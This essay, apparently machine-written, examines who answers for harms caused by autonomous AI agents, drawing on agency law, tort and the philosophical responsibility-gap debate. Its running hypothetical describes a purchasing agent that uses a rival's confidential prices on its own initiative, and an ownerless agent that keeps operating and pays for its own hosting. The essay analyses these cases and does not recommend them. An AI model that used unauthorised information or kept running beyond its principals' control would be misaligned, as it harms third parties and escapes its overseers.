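# Autonomous AI and the responsibility of its principals

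## What autonomy, principal and responsibility mean

The responsibility of principals for autonomous AI is a problem in moral philosophy and law about who, if anyone, must answer when an AI system causes harm by means that no human chose. Such a system, called an *AI agent*, pursues a goal through a series of actions that it selects itself. Its *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The problem predates current technology. In *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) wrote about eBay pseudonyms, game avatars and shopping bots, and asked whether looking for an accountable human would still make sense once a program learned from its surroundings and behaved unpredictably.

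In a hypothetical case, a baker tells an AI agent to cut her flour bill and says nothing about how. The agent comes across a file with the confidential prices a rival bakery has negotiated with a mill, and it demands the same terms from that mill. The mill concludes that the rival has disclosed its prices and withdraws the rival's discount. Over the next year the rival pays €40,000 more for flour. Neither the baker, nor the company that sold her the service, nor the company that trained the underlying model asked for anyone's confidential prices.

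### Principals

The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. When a landlord (the principal) authorises an estate agent to let a flat, the contract the agent signs binds the landlord. Koops and colleagues point out that computer scientists use "agent" in much the same way, for something that works on behalf of somebody else, who sets its task and limits. But a legal agent must be able to hold rights and duties of its own, which software cannot do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a language model cannot consent to the relationship either. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and the term "principal" applies only by analogy.

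An AI agent usually has more than one principal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls the developer "a third person in the room", who has set safeguards and standing instructions before the user types anything. Often another company stands between the developer and the user. In the invented case, the baker is the *user*, the firm that sells her the purchasing service is the *deployer*, and the firm that trained the model is the *developer*.

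AI companies have written this layering into their own rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith define principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its platform, and users. Third parties, such as the rival bakery, fall outside the definition, although the model should still weigh their interests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, in which every instruction has a level of authority and neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override a small set of hard rules.

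An agent's principals can want different things. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose deployer has told it to prefer certain sellers. The user gets the item she wanted, within her budget, and never learns that a cheaper one was available. The agent bought it partly on her behalf and partly on the deployer's, which is why some lawyers would hold several principals jointly responsible for the same loss. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports one such proposal, by Lior, which names the developer and deployer as possible joint principals. Because principals' aims can differ, an excuse available to one may not help another.

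### Two senses of autonomy

*Operational autonomy* is the capacity to select and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, start from a definition in American defence research, which says that an automated system follows rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous one puts together possible courses of action and selects among them to reach a goal. If the baker's computer ordered every Monday from whichever of three listed mills was cheapest, it would be automated. Her agent is autonomous in this sense because it worked out for itself that it could use a rival's prices to bargain.

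The same definition concedes that no machine, and no person, is autonomous in the strict sense of the word. Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user:

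| Level | The user's role | What it would mean for the baker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She runs the search for cheaper flour and asks the agent for help along the way |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent share the work, and she can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only when it meets an obstacle or needs a sign-off |
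| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and decides everything while she watches |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unattended. This matters for responsibility because, when an agent acts autonomously, somebody has normally chosen that setting. The choice only determines how often a human checks on the agent, though, and that human can't tell from it what the agent will do between checks.

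Philosophers use the word differently. Kant, quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, describes autonomy as the will's property of "being a law to itself". A being with *moral autonomy* can impose the moral law on itself and act from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes this from personal autonomy, the wider capacity to live by reasons and motives of one's own. Koops and colleagues tried to give the engineering sense a different name, but their usage did not catch on. They called a program "autonomic" if it could change itself to reach a goal better, and kept "autonomous" for beings that set their own goals and principles, which they thought required self-consciousness.

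Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that no current AI system has autonomy in Kant's sense, and that confusing the two senses does practical damage. An incident report that concludes with "autonomous behaviour" seems to explain what happened, but it leaves out who trained the system, who gave it its permissions and who switched it on. The warning is fair, but using the word correctly doesn't settle who is to blame. If the baker had hired a human buyer who used the stolen prices, the buyer could have taken the blame. Her AI agent has the same freedom of action but, if Medsker and Virmani are right, lacks the moral understanding it would need to be blamed.

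### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

"Responsible" covers at least three relations to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes two of them with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She is *causally responsible* because she caused the explosion. Whether she is *morally responsible*, in the sense of deserving blame, is a separate question. Likewise, the baker is plainly among the causes of her rival's loss, since it would not have happened without her instruction, but this alone doesn't determine whether she deserves blame.

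Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility: control over what one did, and adequate knowledge of it. For somebody who acts through an AI agent, control is largely the power to direct the agent or to prevent or stop what it does. The knowledge condition is harder to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with an example. John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Philosophers disagree about what makes John blameworthy for the broken arm. Some say he must have believed that this very kind of injury could follow. Others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm, whatever he actually believed.

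The disagreement has large consequences for AI agents. If the baker is to blame only when she had leaked price lists in mind, she will nearly always have an excuse, because she uses the agent to find means she had not thought of. If it is enough that she expected some harm to somebody, she may seldom have one. Ignorance is not always an excuse, either. Suppose John had thrown away the gym's manual unread, or walked past a sign describing what the button did. Most philosophers would then blame him for not knowing, and therefore, at least in part, for the arm. A principal who never opens the deployer's warnings is in a similar position.

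*Legal liability* means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay. In criminal law, the state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In tort, the branch of private law that deals with wrongs such as careless injury, the injured person sues, usually for damages, and needs to show only that the claim is more probable than not. In both branches, liability can differ from moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case of a farmer whose haystack might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable, because it judged him by the standard of a reasonable person and not by his own abilities.

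The farmer had at least fallen short of some standard, but under *strict liability* the injured person does not have to prove fault. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, somebody who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure anyone, while a driver has only a duty not to injure anyone carelessly. *Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong that someone else committed, as when an employer pays for what an employee did on the job. The employer may have known nothing about it and had no chance to intervene. Legal liability can therefore exist where both conditions of moral responsibility are missing.

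According to *Acting with AI* (2026), an employer's vicarious liability rests on control over how the work is done. Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. This limit is directly relevant to AI agents, whose principals may specify only the result, as the baker did.

*Attribution* comes before any of this. It means treating an act as the act of a particular person, whether or not that person must pay or be punished. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that courts will treat an AI agent as its deployer's instrument, so that an order the agent places within its task is the deployer's order. On similar reasoning, a court might hold the baker to the flour contract her agent made with the mill. It would still have to decide separately who, if anyone, owes the rival €40,000.

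A *legal person* is an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons. Koops and colleagues add associations, funds and ships, so the status does not depend on having a mind. AI systems currently count in law as software or property, as Krook notes, but several writers have proposed making them legal persons.

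### Four ways the link can fail

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap*, which Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, for cases where it seems someone should be held responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The link between a principal and an AI agent's act can break at four points, and small changes to the baker's story illustrate each one separately.

Suppose she could not foresee the act. The agent has bought her flour for a year by comparing public price lists. It has never used a confidential document for any customer, and the developer's tests showed nothing of the kind. Each offer waits on her screen for an hour before it goes out, so she could cancel this one with a tap. It looks like all the others, and she lets it go. She has control but lacks knowledge, at least of this particular danger.

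In the reverse case, she knows what the agent is about to do but cannot prevent or stop it. The deployer warns her that the agent has found the rival's file and is about to use it. She presses the stop button at once, but the command reaches the server four seconds too late, and the deployer has no faster switch. She did have control weeks earlier, when she decided to let the agent run at the observer level. It is debatable whether that earlier control counts as control over its use of the file.

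In another version, nobody can identify the baker. The agent runs on a rented server, using a model that anyone can download, and whoever set it up used a false name and paid in cryptocurrency. The baker may have known everything and may deserve all the blame, but the rival, who has all of the agent's messages, doesn't know whom to sue. Koops and colleagues saw this as a problem of enforcement, since the law can be clear about who is responsible even when nobody can, with reasonable effort, connect the act to a person. Krook's anonymous user adds a complication, because as long as the user is unknown, so is what the user intended. Hardly any of this depends on autonomy, since people sent anonymous letters long before they had software. However, an agent that needs no further instructions gives its principal fewer occasions to be caught.

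The principal may also no longer exist. Suppose the bakery was a company, and the baker has closed it and it is no longer in the commercial register. Nobody remembered the agent, which still has access to an account with the last of the money it saved on flour and pays for its own hosting every month. It keeps negotiating to buy flour for the closed bakery, and in the third month it uses the rival's prices. It has become an *ownerless agent*, one that keeps operating when no principal exists or none can be identified. Koops and colleagues quote a suggestion from 2004 that financially independent software like this might already be possible. Suing the agent itself would not help the rival much, even if the law allowed it, because the account holds only €900. The agent would be *judgment-proof*, meaning that it has too little money to pay the damages it might owe.

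Each version cuts the link to the baker. Whether it also cuts the link to the deployer and the developer depends on what they knew, what they could have done, and whether they can still be found. This raises the question of whether an AI system's autonomy can release its principals from moral or legal responsibility and, if it can, whether the system should be held responsible instead.

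## Philosophical arguments for and against a responsibility gap

The argument that learning machines leave a gap in responsibility dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who should answer for a machine that changes its own rules while it works. It has four steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
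2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
3. The machine cannot answer for it either.
4. For some of the harm that learning machines cause, then, nobody is responsible.

### Machines that learn on the job

The first step describes how people ordinarily assign responsibility, which Matthias illustrates with a candle. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. For more complicated devices, the operating manual specifies what counts as normal behavior. Knowing what the machine will do gives the operator control over it, and therefore responsibility for it. Sometimes nobody has enough control. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with each radio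 signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would blame the technician and society would simply bear the loss.

Now suppose the rover steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command. The programmer can truthfully say that the method was sound, that he implemented it correctly, and that the decision rested on experience the rover gathered after it landed. Matthias makes the same point about office lifts that learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts learn by trial and error, so the manufacturer can't remove the errors without removing the learning. It may be possible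 to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best achievable average, but the proof can't be used to predict how the lifts will serve a particular passenger on a given day.

Matthias sees these cases as the end of a long development in which programmers have lost control of their products. Someone who writes code line by line can inspect every line. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to probe it with test cases. If it keeps learning in use, earlier test results no longer describe it. An agent that works out of its maker's sight may also do damage long before the maker finds out. Human supervisors would not solve the problem where the machine is faster or better informed than they are, and Matthias doubts that most people would agree to give up such machines.

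He gives almost no support for the third step. In a footnote he sets aside the question of whether machines are really intelligent, because he takes the gap to concern the human side. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together and concludes that it would be unjust to impose either on makers and operators. This conclusion is too quick, because strict and vicarious liability apply to people who may have lacked knowledge or control. The argument, if it succeeds, therefore applies mainly to blame.

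Matthias anticipates much of the later criticism in another footnote, where he admits that the manufacturer of the lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but many of his critics think it is the same one. The baker chose to use an agent whose methods she could not predict, even though she did not choose to use her rival's prices.

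### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued for the step that Matthias had skipped. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. The system does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden, and not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who, if anyone, could be held responsible in the pilot's place.

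Sparrow argues against holding an autonomous weapon's programmers responsible for its actions unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sent it into battle took on that risk. A weapon that learns from its surroundings will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

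The commanding officer seems a more plausible candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells may land off target, and he answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unreliable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they are supposed to choose targets well. If the officer's orders influence the machine's choice without determining it, he may be punished for a decision he did not make.

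That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as a fit target of blame and so of punishment, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved people, so that they would feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in a human's place. Sparrow believes machines will never meet this condition.

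Sparrow goes further than Matthias and concludes that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons if nobody can answer for what they do. He argues that fighting a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, because an army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies like vermin.

The argument depends on how much autonomy the machine has. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. But he is describing an agent that has in some sense chosen its own ends, and he doubts that machines will become that autonomous. His argument therefore needs a machine with enough autonomy to excuse its commander but too little to be blamed itself. He compares such a machine to a child soldier, whom the commander does not fully control and who is too immature to be a proper object of punishment.

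In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann use the same example to draw the opposite conclusion. If a child soldier kills civilians, they expect most people to blame the officer who recruited him. This seems right, because the officer's inability to control an armed child is part of what makes arming the child wrong, so it can hardly excuse the officer. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also rejects Sparrow's argument that none of the humans can be held responsible, and argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide responsibility for what such weapons do.

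### The wish to punish

Outside war, few people think every harm must have a culprit, but they may still want one. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that this desire will itself cause problems.

Danaher separates compensation from punishment. The victim of a robot may go without compensation because nobody could reasonably have foreseen what it would do. Lawmakers can fix this with strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund, but none of these provides a person who deserves punishment. People who suffer harm tend to look for a wrongdoer and want the punishment to match the guilt. Danaher cites psychological research by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish this way even when they say they favour deterrence. As robots cause more harm, people will look for more culprits, and often neither the robot nor its makers will fit. The robot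 probably lacks the beliefs and intentions that guilt requires. Its makers did not intend the harm and were not reckless about it. Where they do deserve some blame, a large team shares it and no member controlled the finished product, so each person's share may be small even when the injury is grave.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher grants this. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he fears that it will lead people to pick scapegoats. So his argument, unlike Matthias's, is largely a prediction that people's desire to punish will be frustrated. It would fail if people were content to punish the machine. Danaher considers this possibility using the example of Basil Fawlty, the sitcom hotelier who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch.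 He thinks that anyone who did this to a robot would be fooling themselves, and adds that manufacturers would have a motive to build robots that attract the blame the manufacturers deserve.

It is also doubtful that the wish should be satisfied. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, report Steven Kraaijeveld's reply that people's retributive intuitions cannot justify retributive blame. If he is right, the rival bakery's anger at losing €40,000 is not evidence that anyone deserves such blame. The rival may still have a valid claim to the money.

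### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the debate had concentrated on blame, which is only one form of responsibility. They distinguished four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
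| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the AI system she relied on reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A state uses a private contractor's software to allocate benefits, and the contractor cannot or will not say why it made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in the first place | A manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her concern |

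Machine learning is only one cause of responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability before AI existed, and that systems which do not learn can produce them too. Trade secrets can also prevent engineers from sharing an explanation they have. Because the gaps have several causes, no single remedy will close them all. Making an algorithm explainable may help a doctor who uses it, but if a few experts can explain a crash months later, that does not mean anyone could have foreseen it.

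The four gaps also differ in what they imply about blame. A failure of active responsibility often creates culpability instead of removing it. For example, a manager who never thought about privacy has no excuse if thinking about it was her job. A person can also be culpable despite a gap in moral accountability. The baker might be unable to explain why her agent used the rival's file but still deserve blame for letting it run unwatched.

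Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the whole arrangement of people and machines respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires that, for every relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do and knows that she may have to answer for what it does. Because these conditions apply to the whole arrangement, nobody has to steer the machine moment by moment. Designers can avoid a gap in culpability by meeting them. When a system fails to meet them and causes harm, the question is whether somebody is to blame for releasing it in that state.

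### Taking a risk knowingly

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that people can in many cases be responsible for harm caused by autonomous AI, and they dispute the premise that responsibility requires control. They describe a driver with epilepsy who gets into her car, has a seizure a few minutes later and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the steering wheel during the seizure. Most people would still hold her responsible, because she knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive.

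They think the same is true of someone who uses an autonomous car or weapon. The user can't predict the particular accident, but the kinds of accident that can happen are limited. Users know, or ought to know, that a car may hit a cyclist and that a weapon may kill civilians. Oimann and Tollon report a similar argument by Johannes Himmelreich, who says that a commander may not control the harm an autonomous weapon does but still controls the risk of that harm.

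The example refutes Matthias's premise, at least if control has to exist at the moment of the harm. But it shows less about blame than it seems to, because the driver is to blame for taking a risk she should not have taken. Suppose instead that she had been free of seizures for five years, took her medication, and had her doctor's permission to drive. She would still know that a seizure was possible, but few people would blame her if she had one. Lauwaert and Oimann write that those who take risks accept responsibility for them, and by "responsible" they mean a justified candidate for punishment. On that view, every careful motorist would be a justified candidate for punishment after an unavoidable collision, since every motorist knows that collisions happen.

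*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) raises a similar objection against Taddeo and Blanchard, who hold that people who deploy a machine knowing it may go wrong make a "moral gambit" and are responsible if it does. The paper replies that a tourist knows she might be mugged but is not responsible if it happens. This example is not quite fair, because the tourist mainly puts herself at risk and there is a mugger to blame, while a company that deploys an AI agent puts other people at risk, often for its own profit. Still, the objection shows that awareness of a danger is not enough for blame. The principal must also have had no good reason to expose others to the danger, or have taken too little care to prevent it.

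Many principals will meet that description. If the baker had read that purchasing agents sometimes exploit leaked documents, and let hers run unsupervised because checking its offers was tedious, she shares the blame. If the deployer knew and did not warn her, the deployer bears most of the blame. Danaher considers treating the release of any highly autonomous machine as reckless, but rejects this as unfair and notes that people do not treat other useful inventions that way. Lauwaert and Oimann likewise concede that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

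### Machines that act with people

In another reply, Sven Nyholm questions Sparrow's assumption that the machine acts alone when it decides to bomb. He argues that an AI system's agency is collaborative, meaning that it acts together with people who set its goals and supervise it, and that their role makes them responsible for the results. An automated car, for instance, does not decide where to go, and its manufacturer can change how it drives.

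Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke raise two difficulties for views of this kind. Responsibility for a group's action may fall on a member who intended no harm and was not careless, or it may spread so widely that nobody answers for anything. Another problem is that supervision comes in degrees. A baker who approves each offer is plainly collaborating with her agent, but at the observer level the collaboration may consist of only one instruction and a monthly bill. Nyholm's view is most convincing when people really supervise, but those are the cases where Matthias's second step was already weakest.

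Köhler compares AI systems to trained dogs. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise the argument, people have long used animals as instruments, and the rules for doing so can also cover AI systems. A dog chooses its own actions, but its owner must still train it and keep it on a lead where necessary. If she has done everything she should and the dog still bites someone, Köhler counts the bite as an accident.

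### Doubts about the gap and its importance

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because he understands responsibility differently from Matthias. Matthias assumes that others may hold a person responsible only if she first meets certain conditions. Tigard follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who reversed this order in 1962. For Strawson, to be responsible is to be someone towards whom resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes are appropriate. Tigard adds that blame is only one of the ways people hold one another responsible, and that these practices adapt to new circumstances. If people cannot blame the baker, they can still demand an explanation from her and expect her to change how she uses the agent.

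Oimann and Tollon (2025) think this old dispute about responsibility underlies much of the new one about AI. They sorted seven authors by whether they base responsibility on a person's capacities, such as control, or on people's practices of holding each other responsible. All those who believed in the gap relied on capacities, while the two who relied on practices, Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, denied it. The sample is small and the sorting depended on those authors' vocabulary, but the pattern helps explain why the two sides so rarely answer each other.

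Whom people actually blame does not settle which side is right. If most people began to blame toddlers, toddlers would still not be blameworthy. Followers of Strawson usually reply that blame must be *fitting*, but they must then say what makes it fitting. If their answer includes knowledge and control, they have accepted Matthias's premise that responsibility requires both. Tigard's argument gives stronger support to the point that a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame.

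According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Peter Königs finds it unclear when responsibility gaps occur and, if they do, why they matter morally. Lauwaert and Oimann make a fuller case for indifference, based on the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent the harm from happening again, which engineers can often do by correcting the system, without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which other rituals, such as funerals, can also do.

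Correcting the system and holding funerals for the dead do not fully answer the worry about a responsibility gap. Engineers correct a system when somebody has a reason to make them, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will put less effort into safety. A strict duty to pay damages could provide some of that reason, though they doubt that it would influence a company that can easily afford them. Funerals honour people who die of natural causes just as well as people who die through somebody's fault. They are enough where there was no wrong to acknowledge, so the claim that a gap would not matter partly depends on whether a harm without a culprit is simply an accident.

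### A careful principal and an unforeseeable act

The hardest case for the critics is one in which everybody behaved well. Suppose the deployer tested the baker's agent thoroughly, barred it from files marked confidential and told the baker honestly about the remaining risks, which were small enough for the service's usefulness to justify. The agent then found the rival's price list, which was not marked confidential, by a route nobody had thought of, and the rival still lost €40,000.

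Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would say this is an accident. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke present this view, no use of technology is free of risk, and society tolerates some risk. If an AI system exceeds the tolerated risk, it is insufficiently under control, and the so-called responsibility gap is really a *control gap*. If the risk stays below the limit, nobody is responsible for the occasional harm, and nobody needs to be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute a related position to Simpson and Müller, who compare AI systems with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is culpable.

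Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues gets no "moral discount" when she does something wrong. That is true, but she is to blame because she did something wrong. In the case of the careful baker, by assumption, nobody did, so there is nobody for the low accident rate to excuse.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a better objection, about who decides what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have had a long time to agree on standards for bridges, but part of the dispute about AI systems is whether such standards are even possible. If experts alone set the standards, they may sincerely conclude that they did all anyone could expect. Courts used to leave the standard of care in medicine largely to doctors but have been moving away from that, partly because professional opinion can favour the profession. This is a reason to be suspicious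 when a company says that its agent's act was unforeseeable, though it does not show that such claims are always false.

Even if it is true, the case still differs in some ways from the collapse of a bridge. The agent chose to use the price list because of what it contained, and a human buyer who did the same might have acted wrongly, which explains why the rival feels cheated and not merely unlucky. But no one deserves blame for an act that resembles a wrong unless there is a wrongdoer, and the resemblance does not change what the baker knew or could have prevented.

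Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for them, but he objects to a kind of weapon that makes it typical that nobody is responsible for a death. Something similar could happen in commerce if a thousand firms replaced their human buyers with AI agents. Harms for which somebody would have deserved blame might become accidents, even if there were fewer of them. A society might reasonably restrict the agents for this reason. It would be deciding how many harms without a culprit to permit, and that decision would not make any particular firm guilty.

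The baker saves money on flour and the deployer earns its fee, while the rival, who agreed to nothing, bears the loss. This is a good argument for making the baker or the deployer pay, but not for blaming them, because it would apply equally if neither had done anything wrong.

A harm that was unforeseeable at first tends to become foreseeable. Once it is known that an agent has exploited an unmarked price list, every deployer has reason to guard against this, and any that fails to do so is careless. A capable agent may keep finding new methods, which can create new responsibility gaps. How often this happens depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Nobody foresaw that the agent would use this file by this route, but a deployer of purchasing software should anticipate from the start that an agent might use information it has no right to use.

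Matthias argues that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee against error and so does not settle the question of responsibility. But people hold surgeons responsible for operating carefully without expecting them to guarantee survival. When a patient dies after a careful operation that was worth the risk, most people conclude that nobody was to blame, not that surgery has a responsibility gap. The careful baker's case looks much the same. It is a gap by the usual definition, because there is a harm that resembles a wrong and nobody is culpable. But it is narrower than the gap Matthias described, and as far as blame is concerned, it is hard to distinguish from an accident.

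### Taking on responsibility without fault

Some philosophers want someone to take responsibility even then. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing, such as a general, accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, as a condition of holding office. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating and add that it does not apply to ordinary users of self-driving cars, who hold no such office. Danaher discusses a comparable rule for senior managers of robotics companies. He sees an advantage in announcing it beforehand, because managers would know what they were accepting and have a reason to install safeguards such as an off switch.

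Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke base their own proposal on rights. They argue that only those who can respect other people's freedom, and who can face blame when they violate it, have a right to act freely. Machines can do neither, so a machine that acts without supervision is using a right borrowed from its user, and the user's duty to respect others comes with that right. The user's responsibility is therefore settled before the machine acts. They expect companies to build safer machines as a result, because users will not want to answer for dangerous ones.

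This is an attractive account of who should deal with the consequences. The baker sent the agent into the market on her behalf, and it would be shabby of her to tell the rival that the matter was none of her business. She ought to stop the agent, explain what she can and perhaps offer to repay what she saved. But the account has the same problem as before when it is applied to blame. A user who took every reasonable care has not disregarded anyone's freedom, and it is unclear how an earlier assignment of responsibility could make her guilty. The account also singles out the user, although the deployer may have known far more about the agent and had far more power to change it.

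These proposals are better read as being about duties to answer for harm and repair it. People can take on these duties by agreement, by accepting an office or by choosing to profit from a risky activity, but they cannot become blameworthy just by signing a form.

### Many hands and many agents

The arguments so far concern a single agent, but harm often comes from the combined work of many people. Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing responsibility among them the *problem of many hands*. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much of the blame belonged to each. Lauwaert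 and Oimann conclude that many hands make responsibility hard to locate, which differs from a true gap, where nobody is responsible.

The distinction is useful, but many hands can also produce a true gap. On the ferry, each contribution was a fault, but in other cases each might be reasonable in itself, and the harm might arise only from a combination that no contributor could have expected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have this possibility in mind when they describe an automated car that depends on its driver, its manufacturer, several software companies, data from other drivers and a licensing authority.

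AI agents that deal with other AI agents make such combinations more likely. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes the many separate parts of even a single agent. A controlling program sends a task to a language model, receives a recommendation, and carries it out with tools such as a search service or a payment system. Different companies may own each part, and the combination can change from one request to the next. Burgess warns that there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human.

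Burgess's solution comes from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that no part can make promises on behalf of another. He infers that responsibility lies "downstream", with whoever accepts an offer or advice. A language model may recommend something foolish, but the controlling program does not have to carry it out. He can imagine people treating AI agents first as artefacts, later as minors and eventually as responsible individuals.

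This helps find the point at which something could have stopped the harm, but it does not identify anyone who deserves blame. A program "did not have to" follow the advice only in the sense that a different program would have refused it, so the next question is who configured it to accept. Burgess says that an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for it, and also that the end user has the final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. Neither claim follows from the rule that every part answers for its own choices, and he does not explain how owner and user should divide responsibility when they are different people.

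Suppose the mill also has an AI agent, which sets its prices. The baker's agent asks for the rival's terms. The mill's agent infers that the rival has broken its promise of confidentiality and cancels the discount. Each company had tested its own agent carefully, and each agent had behaved acceptably in those tests. Nobody had tested them together, because nobody was in charge of both. If the companies knew that their agents would often negotiate with strangers' agents, they should have tested them against some, and both are at fault in the ordinary way for not doing so. If this kind of interaction was new to everyone, there may be no fault at all, and the loss happened because nobody yet had the job of preventing it.

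## How courts connect a machine's acts to people and companies

Even when nobody was careless and a philosopher might call the loss an accident, a court has to decide who bears the €40,000. If no rule makes the baker, the deployer or the developer pay, the rival bakery bears the loss. To make a person or a company pay, judges need a legal rule that connects them to the loss, but they don't need to find that anyone deserves blame.

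Courts can't order a machine to pay. In a 1984 case about a defective baseball-pitching machine, a US appeals court remarked that "robots cannot be sued". Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, quotes the remark but adds that a court can sometimes proceed against a machine as property, as courts do with ships. The owner then loses the machine, which is not itself held responsible.

Private law has four main ways to hold a person or company liable for what a machine does. A court can treat the machine as an instrument and its acts as the user's own. It can find that somebody chose or supervised the machine carelessly, or that the machine was a defective product. It can also hold the principal liable for the machine's acts, as an employer is liable for an employee's.

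### The machine as an instrument

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, anything a company says through a program counts as the company's own statement.

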